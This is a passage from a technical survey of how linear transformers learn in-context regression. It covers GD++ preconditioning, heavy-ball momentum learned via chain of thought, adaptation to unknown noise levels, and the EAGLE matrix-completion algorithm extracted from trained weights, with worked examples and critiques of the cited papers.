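where a_l and b_l are single numbers. If Σ = I, this is exactly GD++. For other covariances, we can rescale the inputs to Σ^-1/2 x, which makes them isotropic. In these coordinates each layer again takes a plain gradient step and multiplies the inputs by the identity plus a multiple of their S_xx. The weights therefore run GD++ on standardised inputs.

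Ahn and colleagues repeated their three-layer experiment with trainable B_l and 10 examples per prompt. The loss again came close to zero and the A_l approached multiples of Σ^-1, while the B_l that affect the loss approached multiples of the identity. A squared error can't be negative, so these runs must have ended near a global minimum. The A_l also became larger from layer to layer, so the later gradient steps were larger. In the worked example, h also rises, from 1.8 to 3.7 and then 7.2, because the inputs shrink and their condition number improves.

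The theory still doesn't show whether training reaches such weights. The gradient may not be exactly zero at any weights of this form, and the theorem doesn't show that these weights minimise the loss, which can have other critical points. As in the simpler setting, Ahn and colleagues fixed all the other blocks in advance.

### Layers that share their weights

A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it has to use the same c and h each time, which is a disadvantage for GD++. In the worked example, reusing c = 1/3 in the second layer would lower the condition number only to 3.7, while a new c would lower it to 2.4. Similarly, von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained layer applied ten times performed worse than five trained layers with separate weights. The looped model's predictions were still close to those of GD++, and averaging its weights with the GD++ weights also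 worked.

Sharing weights simplifies the theory because there is only one layer to analyse. According to *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026), Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) showed that looped transformers can implement gradient descent for in-context linear regression. That analysis also keeps certain blocks of the weight matrices fixed.

### When the model writes down its estimates

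Chain of thought is another way to reuse a layer. The model of Huang and colleagues takes one gradient step per pass and appends each new estimate to the prompt. They assumed far more examples than input dimensions, so the eigenvalues of S_xx/n are all close to 1. Under this assumption, more advanced methods have no better convergence rate than gradient descent.

Cai and Cao asked whether the model can learn a faster algorithm than the one it imitates. They kept the ratio of examples to dimensions fixed, so that the eigenvalues stay spread out, and gave each estimate a positional code for its step. Training has two stages:

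- In the first stage, the model sees the estimates of gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and learns to predict the next one.
- In the second stage, it continues from its own estimates, and the loss is the average squared distance between these estimates and the true w, over all steps.

They found that the model learns to approximate the heavy-ball method, although neither stage provides examples of it. Heavy-ball adds momentum to gradient descent by repeating a fraction of the previous change. With S = S_xx/n and g = S_xy/n, its update is

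w_(t+1) = w_t − α_t (S w_t − g) + β_t (w_t − w_(t−1)).

If the last step increased a coordinate by 0.4 and β_t is 0.2, the momentum term increases it by another 0.08.

The model can use momentum because its earlier estimates remain in the prompt. Cai and Cao prove that most blocks of the weights stay at zero throughout training. Multiplying out the remaining ones gives the learned update

w_(t+1) = w_t − α S w_t + a_t g + Σ_k b_(t,k) w_k,

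where the sum runs over all estimates so far. The numbers a_t and b_(t,k) can differ between steps because the layer reads the positional codes, but α is the same at every step. Gradient descent is the case where a_t = α and every b_(t,k) is zero.

Their theorem compares the trained model to the heavy-ball method with the best α_t and β_t for the second-stage loss. In the second half of the steps, the mean squared distance between the model's estimate t+1 and heavy-ball's estimate t is at most a small fraction of heavy-ball's mean squared error.

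After t steps, every estimate has the form p(S) w, where w is the true weight vector and p is a polynomial of degree at most t with no constant term. Cai and Cao prove that heavy-ball computes the best such polynomial at every step. The layer can adjust every coefficient except the highest, which depends on α. This coefficient shrinks exponentially over the steps, so the model's polynomial of degree t+1 approaches the best one of degree t, which explains the one-step delay. The layer appends estimates and leaves the inputs unchanged, so the degree grows by only one per pass and the layer cannot improve the condition number the way GD++ does.

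We can calculate the speed-up over gradient descent from the eigenvalues of S, though the theorem doesn't give a number for it. If n and d are large and r = d/n, these eigenvalues lie between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)², by the Marchenko-Pastur law. For r = 0.1, the range is 0.47 to 1.73. The best heavy-ball method then reduces the squared error about tenfold per step, while gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate reduces it about threefold in the slowest directions. The gain depends on the teacher's learning rate being fixed. With a different, well-chosen rate at each step, gradient descent could match heavy-ball at one chosen final step, but not at every step before it.

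The theorem makes restrictive assumptions: nearly all weights start at zero, one block stays frozen, and d/n is at most 0.1. The proof also assumes that (d/n)² times the number of steps is at least 1024 (log d)^(1/4), which requires more than 100,000 steps.

The experiments used 24 steps and d/n = 1/2, which is outside this regime. Cai and Cao used 12 or 16 input dimensions, small random starting weights and no frozen blocks. After both stages of training, the model's error closely matched that of a well-tuned heavy-ball method. Without positional codes, or after only the first stage, the model performed about as well as gradient descent. Training with only the second stage failed in every configuration they tested because the gradients became infinite or undefined, and lower learning rates only delayed this.

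The trained matrices had the predicted blocks. The block of Q that connects the positional codes had clear off-diagonal entries, which a model needs to combine different estimates. But Cai and Cao don't report whether these entries give the last two estimates the weights β_t and −β_t, as the heavy-ball formula would. The layer can use all earlier estimates, so it could reach the same polynomial in another way. Among polynomials of a given degree, the excess loss equals the mean squared distance from the best one, so any model of this form that minimises the loss at a step must produce nearly the same estimate as heavy-ball. The match in error is therefore stronger evidence that the model's estimates match those of heavy-ball than that its weights contain a momentum term.

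## What does the model learn when the noise level is unknown?

When the noise has the same variance in every prompt, training can build the right amount of shrinkage into the weights. Vladymyrov and colleagues made this impossible by drawing a new noise level σ and a new w for each prompt. They added normal noise of variance σ² to the example labels and trained the network to predict w^T x_q without noise. The network doesn't receive σ, so it has to infer from the examples how much to shrink its estimate.

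When σ is known, ridge regression is the best estimator. If S_xx is close to its average nI, the ridge estimate is roughly the least-squares estimate multiplied by n/(n + σ²). With n = 20 examples, this factor is 20/21 ≈ 0.95 for σ = 1 and 20/29 ≈ 0.69 for σ = 3. A network that always used 0.95 would make its estimates about 38% too large on prompts with σ = 3.

The approximation is rough for the 10-dimensional inputs in the study. The eigenvalues of S_xx range from about 1.7 to 58 by the Marchenko-Pastur law. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate by λ/(λ + σ²) along a direction with eigenvalue λ, so for σ = 3 it keeps about 87% of the estimate along the direction with the largest eigenvalue and 16% along the direction with the smallest. A good algorithm therefore has to use both the noise level and the eigenvalues of S_xx.

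### Every layer keeps a linear model

A layer multiplies all tokens by the same matrix, so several layers together also multiply them by a single matrix. Write this matrix as T = [M u; −w^T a], where w now stands for the network's current estimate. An example (x_i, y_i) then becomes

(M x_i + y_i u, a y_i − w^T x_i),

and the query (x_q, 0) becomes (M x_q, −w^T x_q). This is the full form of the theorem mentioned earlier, which Vladymyrov and colleagues prove for models that mask the query out of G: every layer maintains a linear model of the original inputs. Before the first layer, M = I, a = 1, and u and w are zero.

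The coefficients M, u, a and w can depend on the examples in complicated ways, since each layer computes them from high-degree polynomials. The theorem therefore allows the shrinkage to vary with the noise, although the prediction stays linear in x_q. Vladymyrov and colleagues give an example of this limit for normal inputs and noiseless linear labels. When n is much larger than d, the cosine similarity between the examples' label slots and the squares of their first input coordinates is, with high probability, at most 0.1 in every layer.

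Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, use this result to derive a lower bound on the loss. For any target function and normal inputs, no linear transformer of any depth has a lower expected squared error than the best linear function of the input plus a constant. The bound follows from the theorem because the examples are independent of the query. A feed-forward layer that multiplies token entries with each other removes this limit. The next attention layer can then do regression on the products, although covering all quadratic functions of 10 inputs requires tokens with 66 feature coordinates.

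If the target is nonlinear, the part that a linear model cannot fit acts like label noise. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive this in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* for one simplified layer in the high-dimensional limit, with labels f(w^T x) plus noise. The layer uses only the linear component of f. If f is the sine function and w^T x has variance 1, this component is 0.61 w^T x, and the remainder adds 0.064 to the noise variance. If f has no linear component, as with a parabola centred on zero, longer prompts and more varied training tasks don't reduce the error.

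### Four numbers per layer

Vladymyrov and colleagues analyse the diagonal layers described earlier. Let p_x and q_x be the values of P and Q for the input coordinates, and p_y and q_y their values for the label. For a token (x_i, y_i), the product P G Q e_i has the input part

p_x q_x S_xx x_i + p_x q_y y_i S_xy

and the label part

p_y q_x S_xy^T x_i + p_y q_y S_yy y_i.

Summing the products over all heads gives four numbers, ω_xx, ω_xy, ω_yx and ω_yy. The first subscript letter marks the slot that changes, and the second marks which slot of the same token determines the change.

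| Number | Flow | What the layer adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω_xx | x to x | ω_xx S_xx x_i to the input | improves the condition number |
| ω_yx | x to y | ω_yx S_xy^T x_i to the label | takes a gradient step |
| ω_xy | y to x | ω_xy y_i S_xy to the input | changes the size of later steps |
| ω_yy | y to y | ω_yy S_yy y_i to the label | rescales the labels |

GD++ uses only ω_xx and ω_yx. Its layers never use S_yy, so it cannot measure the noise. Its estimate is a polynomial in S_xx, with coefficients fixed by the weights, times S_xy, so it is linear in the labels. Its expected error therefore depends on the noise only through the average variance, and GD++ can do no better than ridge regression with the average of σ² in place of the true value.

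The four numbers are independent when a layer has several heads, but a single head always has ω_xx ω_yy = ω_xy ω_yx. The trained models in the study had one head per layer. If such a layer conditions the inputs, takes a gradient step and rescales the labels, ω_xy cannot be zero. A nonzero ω_xy in these models is therefore not evidence that the y-to-x flow is useful by itself.

### How the labels reveal the noise

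A layer with only ω_yy multiplies every label by 1 + ω_yy S_yy, where S_yy is the sum of squared labels. This includes the query's label slot, which holds the negative of the current prediction. If ω_yy is negative, the prediction shrinks more when the labels are large. The shrinkage works best after earlier layers have subtracted a linear fit from the labels, because S_yy then mostly measures noise. The table gives the averages for 20 examples and 10 input dimensions.

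| σ | n/(n + σ²) | Average S_yy at the start | Average S_yy after a least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 220 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 380 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 700 | 250 |

At the start, S_yy is a poor measure of noise because it also depends on the length of the true weight vector. For σ = 1, its standard deviation is about 117, not much less than the difference of 160 between its averages for σ = 1 and σ = 3. After the fit, its standard deviation is only 4.5 for σ = 1 and 40 for σ = 3.

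Suppose a layer with ω_yy = −0.0033 comes after the fit. On average it multiplies the prediction by 0.97 for σ = 1 and by 0.70 for σ = 3, close to the factors in the table. But for σ = 5 the factor is 0.18 instead of 0.44, and for σ = 7 it is negative. The layer's factor changes linearly with S_yy, while n/(n + σ²) follows a curve, so one rescaling layer can match the curve at only two noise levels.

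Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to match ridge regression when σ has two possible values, for inputs of variance 1/n and an unlimited number of examples. The first layer takes a gradient step and the second rescales. Matching ridge regression at both noise levels gives two equations in two unknowns, the step size and ω_yy.

One layer cannot compute the shrunk estimate, because the estimate contains the product of S_yy and S_xy, and a single layer uses G only once. Consistent with this, one-layer models with full, diagonal and GD++ weights had almost identical losses (0.907, 0.906 and 0.907) in the experiments with σ between 0 and 5.

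*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) gives a more general condition for when depth helps. It compares linear attention models that have feed-forward blocks and can pass the same total amount of information between tokens. Several layers are better than one only if the results of earlier layers change what later layers should extract. If w is normally distributed, the noise level is fixed and prompts are very long, the remaining uncertainty about w doesn't depend on the examples, so one layer is optimal. With short prompts, S_xx varies between prompts, which gives depth another use, as in GD++.

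The condition for a single layer fails when the noise level is unknown, because the remaining uncertainty about w then depends on the size of the residuals. Raj and Reddy test their theory without varying the noise. They use weight vectors arranged in a binary tree, where each layer can determine which branch to follow next, and their trained models reproduced the predicted advantage of depth.

### Adapting the step size

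The y-to-x flow leaves the labels unchanged, so it affects the prediction only through later layers. Suppose one layer has only ω_xy and the next has only ω_yx. The first layer replaces each input x_j with x_j + ω_xy y_j S_xy, but it doesn't change the query's input, because the query's label slot is zero. The next layer then computes

Σ_j y_j (x_j + ω_xy y_j S_xy) = (1 + ω_xy S_yy) S_xy.

This is the usual gradient step with its size multiplied by 1 + ω_xy S_yy. When ω_xy is negative, the step is smaller on prompts with large labels. Smaller steps limit how closely the estimate fits the noise, much as early stopping does.

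Vladymyrov and colleagues derive a similar factor by approximation. They split each label into the least-squares fit and a residual r_j, then drop a term that comes from the fit. This gives the factor 1 + ω_xy ρ, where ρ = Σ_j r_j² is the residual sum of squares. The dropped term isn't small in the first layer. In the experimental setting, the fitted part of S_yy averages 200 + 10σ², while ρ averages 10σ². The first layer's factor therefore depends on signal strength as well as noise. In later layers, the labels consist mostly of residuals, so S_yy is closer to ρ.

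### Where the momentum analogy stops

The vector u in the matrix T records how much of each label the layers have mixed into its input. Vladymyrov and colleagues compare it to momentum, which the heavy-ball method above also uses. Let S'_xx, S'_xy and S'_yy be the sums computed from the tokens that the current layer receives. For diagonal weights, one layer makes the updates

u ← (I + ω_xx S'_xx) u + a ω_xy S'_xy,

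w ← (1 + ω_yy S'_yy) w − ω_yx M^T S'_xy.

Let w_LS be the least-squares estimate. Multiplying out gives

S'_xy = (M + u w_LS^T) S_xx (a w_LS − w) + a ρ u.

The paper has an extra factor a in front of u w_LS^T. The expression S_xx (a w_LS − w) is half the negative gradient of Σ_j (a y_j − w^T x_j)². So u accumulates transformed gradients from earlier layers, and the term a ρ u adds them to the next update of w.

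In the simplest form of momentum, the estimate changes only through the accumulated vector, and the step size and decay are fixed numbers. A diagonal layer also adds the current gradient directly to w and rescales w. It multiplies the gradients by matrices that depend on the prompt. The value of a can also change from layer to layer, which moves the target a w_LS.

The momentum-like term is also proportional to ρ, so when the labels have no noise, it disappears and u affects w only through the matrix in front of the gradient. Ordinary momentum speeds up convergence on noiseless problems too, so that benefit cannot explain this term. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that diagonal layers can carry gradients forward, but they don't report how large u becomes in trained models, so it is unclear how much trained layers rely on this.

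### Trained models against ridge regression

As in the noiseless experiments, the prompts had 20 examples and 10 input dimensions, and the models had one to seven layers. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained each model for 200,000 steps on batches of 2,048 prompts and tested it on 100,000 new prompts. They drew the noise level σ either uniformly between 0 and a maximum of up to 7, or from the set {1, 3} or {1, 3, 5}. They again report the best of five runs because some got stuck at a high loss.

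They compared the models with three versions of ridge regression:

- Constant ridge uses a single noise variance for all prompts, tuned for each distribution of σ.
- Adaptive ridge estimates the variance for each prompt as ρ/(n − d).
- Tuned adaptive ridge also multiplies this estimate by a constant and caps it, with both values chosen to minimise the evaluation loss.

All three have the advantage of exact matrix inversion. The table shows how far each loss exceeds that of ridge regression with the true σ.

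| Method | σ up to 1 | σ up to 3 | σ up to 5 | σ up to 7 | σ in {1, 3} | σ in {1, 3, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ridge | 0.009 | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Adaptive ridge | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Tuned adaptive ridge | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.009 | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Diagonal, 2 layers | 0.214 | 0.188 | 0.242 | 0.259 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
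| Diagonal, 4 layers | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Diagonal, 7 layers | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Full, 2 layers | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.202 | 0.276 |
| Full, 4 layers | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Full, 7 layers | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

GD++ matches constant ridge in five of the six columns, as expected from the argument about S_yy. In the other column, its loss is slightly lower, which must be due to sampling error or imperfect tuning of the baseline, since GD++ cannot beat the best constant. More layers don't help GD++. With σ up to 7, its loss stays at 0.530 from the second layer to the seventh.

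Full and diagonal models improve with depth. For σ up to 5, the two-layer models behave as if the noise had a single value in the middle of the range, though they have a lower loss than GD++. Models with three or more layers improve across the whole range. Four layers are enough to outperform adaptive ridge when σ can reach 4 or more.

The paper states that models with five or more layers match or outperform tuned adaptive ridge on the uniform distributions, but its results support this only for wide noise ranges. With σ up to 3, even the seven-layer models have slightly higher losses than that method. Both kinds of model beat it with five or more layers when σ ranges up to 6 or 7.

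The learned algorithm beats these baselines but isn't necessarily optimal, as Vladymyrov and colleagues acknowledge. The best possible predictor would average the ridge estimates for all values of σ, weighted by each value's probability given the examples. None of the baselines does this, so the experiments don't measure how far the trained models are from the optimum. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because the estimate ρ/(n − d) has a standard deviation of 45% of the true variance when there are 10 more examples than dimensions.

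Vladymyrov and colleagues also tried an iterative version of adaptive ridge that uses gradient descent instead of matrix inversion. It needed about 100 iterations to perform as well as the exact version, while the trained models needed fewer than 10 layers. But unlike a general-purpose method, the trained models have separate weights in each layer, fitted to this distribution of prompts.

### How well do diagonal models explain full ones?

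A full model can represent everything a diagonal model can, so if its loss is higher, training did not reach a better solution that the model could represent. This happened with two layers and σ in {1, 3, 5}, where the full model had a loss of 0.276 and the diagonal model had a loss of 0.246.

On the uniform noise distributions, the diagonal analysis accounts for most of the performance of the full models. Diagonal and full models usually have similar losses, and their errors at each noise level are also similar. The diagonal form also explains the earlier finding that shallow full models beat GD++ on noiseless labels. With two layers, diagonal weights reach a loss of 0.265, almost the same as full weights, so the y-to-x and y-to-y flows are enough to produce this gain without off-diagonal weights.

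The gap between the full and diagonal models is largest when σ has only a few possible values. For σ in {1, 3}, the seven-layer full model has a loss of 0.010, compared with 0.018 for the diagonal model. Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that the diagonal model may have reached a bad local minimum or that the two models may differ fundamentally. For σ in {1, 3, 5}, the seven-layer full model has a loss of 0.035, compared with 0.046 for the diagonal model, although they write that the full model's greater flexibility did not lead to better losses in this case.

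On noise levels outside {1, 3}, the diagonal model instead has the lower error. The full model may extrapolate worse because it fits the training distribution better. An ideal predictor for this distribution would always average the ridge estimates for σ = 1 and σ = 3, even on a prompt with σ = 5, because it would assign zero probability to every other noise level.

In a four-layer full model trained on σ in {1, 3}, P and Q were strongly diagonal, but Vladymyrov and colleagues also saw signs of a low-rank component, which the diagonal analysis does not cover. Such a component can single out particular input directions, although all directions are equivalent in the task. They did not determine what the component does.

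Intermediate predictions suggest that the models also reach similar results in different ways. Vladymyrov and colleagues read out a prediction after every layer of models trained on σ up to 5. In GD++, early layers did best on noisy prompts and later layers did best on less noisy ones, as in gradient descent with early stopping. Diagonal models started the same way, then improved sharply, especially at low noise. In full models, low-noise predictions improved first, and high-noise predictions then became less accurate, especially in the last layer. Vladymyrov and colleagues believe that full and diagonal models are not equivalent despite similar losses, but they consider the question open.

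## How is an explicit algorithm extracted from the weights?

Algorithm extraction starts from the full trained matrices and simplifies them step by step until only an explicit update rule is left. Lutz and colleagues did this for linear transformers that complete matrices. Vladymyrov and colleagues instead chose a diagonal form for P and Q in advance and measured how much of the full models' performance it explains.

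### Filling in the corner of a matrix

Each prompt is a matrix with 20 rows and 20 columns, divided into four blocks:

X = [A C; B D].

A is 18 × 18. The 2 × 2 corner D is missing, and the prompt has zeros in its place. The whole matrix and A both have rank 10, so every row of B is a combination of rows of A. The same combination of the rows of C gives D. This means D = B A⁺ C, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts A in the directions where A is not zero. For example, in the rank-one matrix [2 4; 3 ?], the second row is 1.5 times the first, so the missing entry is 3 × ½ × 4 = 6.

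Lutz and colleagues generate X as a product of two random matrices with ten columns each, whose variances shrink by 30% from one column to the next. This gives X a condition number of about 1,000. They also add noise of variance 0.01 in half of the prompts.

Each row is one token. The first 18 rows each hold 18 inputs and two labels, and the last two rows are queries without labels, so the task is in-context linear regression with two labels. A mask keeps the two query rows out of G. Training minimises the squared error on D over 20,000 steps, with 1,024 new matrices in each step.

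### From eight heads to two numbers per layer

Lutz and colleagues first pruned the model from eight heads per layer to one, which had little effect on the test error. A layer then has one P and one Q with 400 entries each.

Next they set small entries to zero. The threshold for each matrix was 1.5 times the mean absolute value of its entries, a factor they picked by experiment and did not tune further. For a matrix with 18 equal diagonal entries and almost nothing else, this removes every entry smaller than about 7% of a diagonal one. They then clustered the remaining entries and gave each cluster a single value. Counting zero, two values were enough for Q and three for P. They chose these numbers by comparing the predictions of the simplified and original networks, and confirmed that the simplified weights performed as well.

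They also tested whether the resulting matrices were sparse, random or of low rank. With full access to the data, both were almost diagonal:

Q ≈ [α1 I 0; 0 0], P ≈ [α2 I 0; 0 α3 I].

Rotating the 18 input coordinates doesn't change the distribution of the prompts, so by the earlier symmetry argument we already expect the input blocks to be multiples of the identity. But symmetry would allow a nonzero label block in Q, which would let the layer use the size of the labels. We therefore learn something about the algorithm from finding that this block is zero, and from the values of α1, α2 and α3.

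To get the update rule, take a token with input part a and label part c. Q turns it into (α1 a, 0), G turns this into α1 (A^T A a, C^T A a), and P multiplies the two parts by α2 and α3. For all rows together, the layer makes the changes

A ← A + α1α2 A A^T A, B ← B + α1α2 B A^T A,

C ← C + α1α3 A A^T C, D ← D + α1α3 B A^T C.

Only the products α1α2 and α1α3 matter, so each layer has two effective numbers.

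The last simplification concerns how these numbers change with depth. Let ‖A‖ be the largest singular value of A in the current layer, and let ρ = 1/‖A‖². Lutz and colleagues found that α1α2 is close to −ηρ and α1α3 is close to −γρ, with η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9 in every layer. They call the resulting rule EAGLE (Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation):

A ← A − ηρ A A^T A, B ← B − ηρ B A^T A,

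C ← C − γρ A A^T C, D ← D − γρ B A^T C.

Because α3 multiplies the updates of both C and D, D approaches the negative of the missing block, as in the regression constructions. The published pseudocode has this minus sign but returns D without reversing its sign, while the convergence proof has a plus sign.

### One singular value, and a puzzle about η

The update of A leaves its singular vectors unchanged and replaces each singular value s with

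s (1 − ηρ s²).

As in GD++, large singular values shrink by a larger factor, which improves the conditioning of A. The largest has ρs² = 1, so the update multiplies it by 1 − η, which leaves two thirds of it when η = 1/3 and reduces it to zero when η = 1.

The rank-one example shows why this would be harmful. With A = 2, B = 3, C = 4 and ρ = 1/4, the theorem's constants η = 1/3 and γ = 1 give D = −6 after one update, which is the exact answer with its sign reversed. With η = 1 and γ = 1.9, the first update gives D = −11.4 and reduces A and B to zero. Every later update has A or B as a factor, so D would stay wrong.

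The trained network avoids this in the first layer because it doesn't compute ‖A‖ for the current prompt. Its weights contain one fixed number per layer, which Lutz and colleagues found matches the largest norm typically seen in a training batch. If a prompt's squared norm is a quarter of the maximum squared norm, the layer multiplies the prompt's largest singular value by 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A prompt whose squared norm is more than twice the maximum would cause the computation to diverge. Lutz and colleagues attribute occasional spikes in the training loss to such prompts.

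This explanation is incomplete for later layers. Let R be the largest norm in the batch. With η = 1, the first layer turns a singular value of 0.58R into 0.385R, the highest value that any singular value up to R can reach. A second layer scaled to this new maximum would reduce that singular value to zero. Unusually large prompts may keep the maximum higher, or the effective η may be below 1, but Lutz and colleagues do not discuss the problem. In some passages they include an additional factor of 1/3 in ρ, which would remove the problem, but their description of the extraction gives the fitted scale without this factor.

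### Low-rank attention and data on several machines

Lutz and colleagues trained two further kinds of model to see whether restrictions on computation would produce a different algorithm.

In the first, the query and key matrices had rank 5, and the value and projection matrices had rank 7. The input blocks of P and Q then cannot be multiples of the identity. Instead, both resembled S S^T, where S is an 18 × 5 matrix with random orthonormal columns. After rescaling and correcting for sign, the two blocks still differed by 28%. The rule is the same except that AS and BS replace A and B inside the products:

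A ← A − ηρ (AS)(AS)^T(AS) S^T.

Numerical analysts call this sketching, and it reduces the computation needed for each update. But the network probably didn't learn to randomise. Every choice of five directions is equally good for this data, as with the rank-one heads described earlier, so random starting weights would also produce random-looking directions.

The other kind of model simulates data spread over several machines. Each machine has its own columns of A and B, and all machines share C and D. The experimenters assigned one head to each machine and let that head compute attention only on the machine's own data, but they didn't restrict what the projection matrix could send to other machines. After training, each machine sent only its updates to C and D and kept the changes to its own A and B, although the experimenters hadn't required this. They made all heads share the same query,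 key and value matrices, so the updates on different machines are similar partly by design.

The layer-by-layer comparison by Lutz and colleagues covered all three settings. The table shows the mean squared difference per entry between the extracted rule and the networks, multiplied by 10,000.

| Setting | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 2.36 | 5.27 | 3.70 | 2.16 |
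| Several machines | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Low-rank attention | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The entries of X have a mean square of about 0.1, so the largest difference is about half a percent of that. However, with full access, only four of the 400 entries belong to D. If the rule missed each of those four by 0.2 and reproduced the rest perfectly, the mean squared difference would be 4 × 10^-4, less than the largest value in the table. The comparison therefore mainly tests how well the rule describes the changes to A. For the output itself, Lutz and colleagues report that fixing γ/η at 1.92 in all layers gave a squared prediction error of 3.5 × 10^-4, compared with about 10^-3 for the network's own error.

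### Convergence and comparison with standard solvers

For full access, Lutz and colleagues prove that EAGLE with η = 1/3 and γ = 1 needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) iterations to reach an error ε, where κ is the condition number of A A^T. This is the same order as GD++. The order is correct, but the explicit count in their proof is too low. The proof gives about 0.6 ln κ iterations before the fast final phase. One update with η = 1/3 can divide κ by at most 9/4, so the first phase actually takes about 1.2 ln κ iterations. If A has a condition number of 100, κ is 10,000 and this phase takes about 11 iterations.

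On 240 × 240 matrices, EAGLE needed about a hundredth as many iterations as the conjugate gradient method when A had a condition number of 10,000. But each EAGLE iteration multiplies whole matrices, while conjugate gradient multiplies a matrix by a vector (or by two, for two missing columns). At this size, an EAGLE iteration takes over a hundred times more arithmetic, which cancels the advantage unless the hardware is much faster at matrix products. A direct solver based on QR decomposition takes about as much arithmetic as a few EAGLE iterations, whatever the condition number. EAGLE is not an obvious replacement for standard solvers when all the data is in one place.

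Sketching makes each iteration faster but doesn't clearly reduce the total time. An iteration took 21 milliseconds with all 240 columns, and 16, 7 and 5 milliseconds with 120, 60 and 30. But Lutz and colleagues found that the number of iterations grows in proportion to the reduction in columns. Multiplying the two gives relative total times of 21, 32, 28 and 40, so the unsketched version is the fastest. Sketching is more useful when an algorithm can access only part of the data at a time. In that setting, EAGLE was faster than stochastic gradient descent for sketches with at least a quarter of the columns. Lutz and colleagues explain why the sketched version should converge but don't state a theorem for it.

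The best case for EAGLE is data on several machines, where sending data is often slower than computing. Both EAGLE and gradient descent transmit only updates to C and D, and gradient descent needed 10 to 100 times more rounds of communication. The convergence theorem depends on a diversity index α, which measures how well the machines' data cover every direction. For each unit vector v, project v onto the column space of each machine's A and average the squared lengths. The index is the smallest such average. The number of rounds is of the order

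log κ_max + (1/α) log(1/ε),

where κ_max is the largest condition number on any machine. If each machine's columns span the whole space, α is 1. If two machines cover orthogonal halves, α is 1/2. (Lutz and colleagues write that orthogonal subspaces give α = 1, which contradicts their definition.) The improvement in conditioning happens separately on each machine, so it can't make up for directions that a machine's data don't contain.

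### What comes from the weights

EAGLE as tested on these problems combines what the network learned with choices by the researchers.

| Part of the algorithm | Trained network | Algorithm in the tests and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of P and Q | Almost diagonal | Exactly diagonal |
| Scale ρ | One fixed number per layer | Computed from the current A |
| Constants | η ≈ 1, γ ≈ 1.9 | η = 1/3, γ = 1 in the theorems |
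| Sketch | Fixed after training | New random sketch in every iteration |
| Number of iterations | Fixed by the depth | As many as the desired accuracy requires |

The scale is the most important of these differences. EAGLE estimates ‖A‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by A and A^T, so it works however large or small the entries of A are. Lutz and colleagues describe the rule as parameter-free, which is true of the algorithm they wrote down, but the trained network has parameters fitted to its training distribution and can fail on matrices with larger entries.

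Lutz and colleagues also tested how sensitive the algorithm is to its step sizes. Multiplying η and γ by a common factor between 0.2 and 2 hardly changed the best result within 200 iterations. If they started from the theorem's constants, the largest η they tested was 2/3, below the value of about 1 that they read from the weights.

### Did the network discover a new algorithm?

With a single label, EAGLE is GD++ with c = ηρ and h = γρ. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that the update is the same but object to calling it gradient descent. They argue that the network was never given a weight vector as a training target and only transforms data into other data. They also consider the conditioning of A more central than the gradient step.

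The first argument concerns interpretation, since both descriptions produce the same numbers. By the theorem of Vladymyrov and colleagues described earlier, every layer does keep a weight vector. Lutz and colleagues themselves derive a version of EAGLE that updates an explicit weight matrix W by

W ← W − γρ (W A − B) A^T,

with A and B changing as before. This is a gradient step on the transformed data, and multiplying W by the original C gives the same prediction as EAGLE after every iteration.

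Their second argument points to an older relative. If η = 1/3 and we rescale A to have norm 1 after every update, the rule for A becomes

A ← ½ (3I − A A^T) A.

This is a Newton-Schulz iteration, from a family that dates to Schulz's work in 1933. Lutz and colleagues call it an iteration for matrix inversion, but the standard form for an inverse is X ← X(2I − A X), where X approaches the inverse of A. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) uses that form. *SoftServe* (2026) implements both forms and uses the one with the factor ½(3I − ...) for square roots and inverse square roots. *PRISM* (2026) notes that closely related iterations compute the matrix sign and the polar factor, the matrix left after setting all nonzero singular values to 1. In EAGLE, the rescaled A approaches its polar factor, and the inverse needed for the prediction comes from the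 accumulated updates to C and D.

The network discovered the algorithm in the sense that Lutz and colleagues gave it no normal equations and no iterations to imitate. Researchers already knew the central update, however. Von Oswald and colleagues had described GD++ in 2023, and Vladymyrov and colleagues had proved its fast convergence. The extraction adds evidence that full matrices, trained on a harder task, reach this form under several restrictions. It also led to the versions for sketched and distributed data.

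### Separating the learned part from the design

Later work by the same group made extraction possible for models with a softmax, whose trained weights often show little visible structure. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) randomly permuted the input coordinates and the class labels inside each layer, ran attention, and then undid the permutation. They drew new permutations in every forward pass because the weights could absorb a fixed one. The procedure forces interchangeable coordinates to be treated alike, so it partly imposes the regular pattern seen in the weights. To check that it hadn't changed the learned behaviour, they compared the resulting models with ordinary ones. After averaging predictions over five training runs, the probabilities that the two kinds of model gave to the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98.

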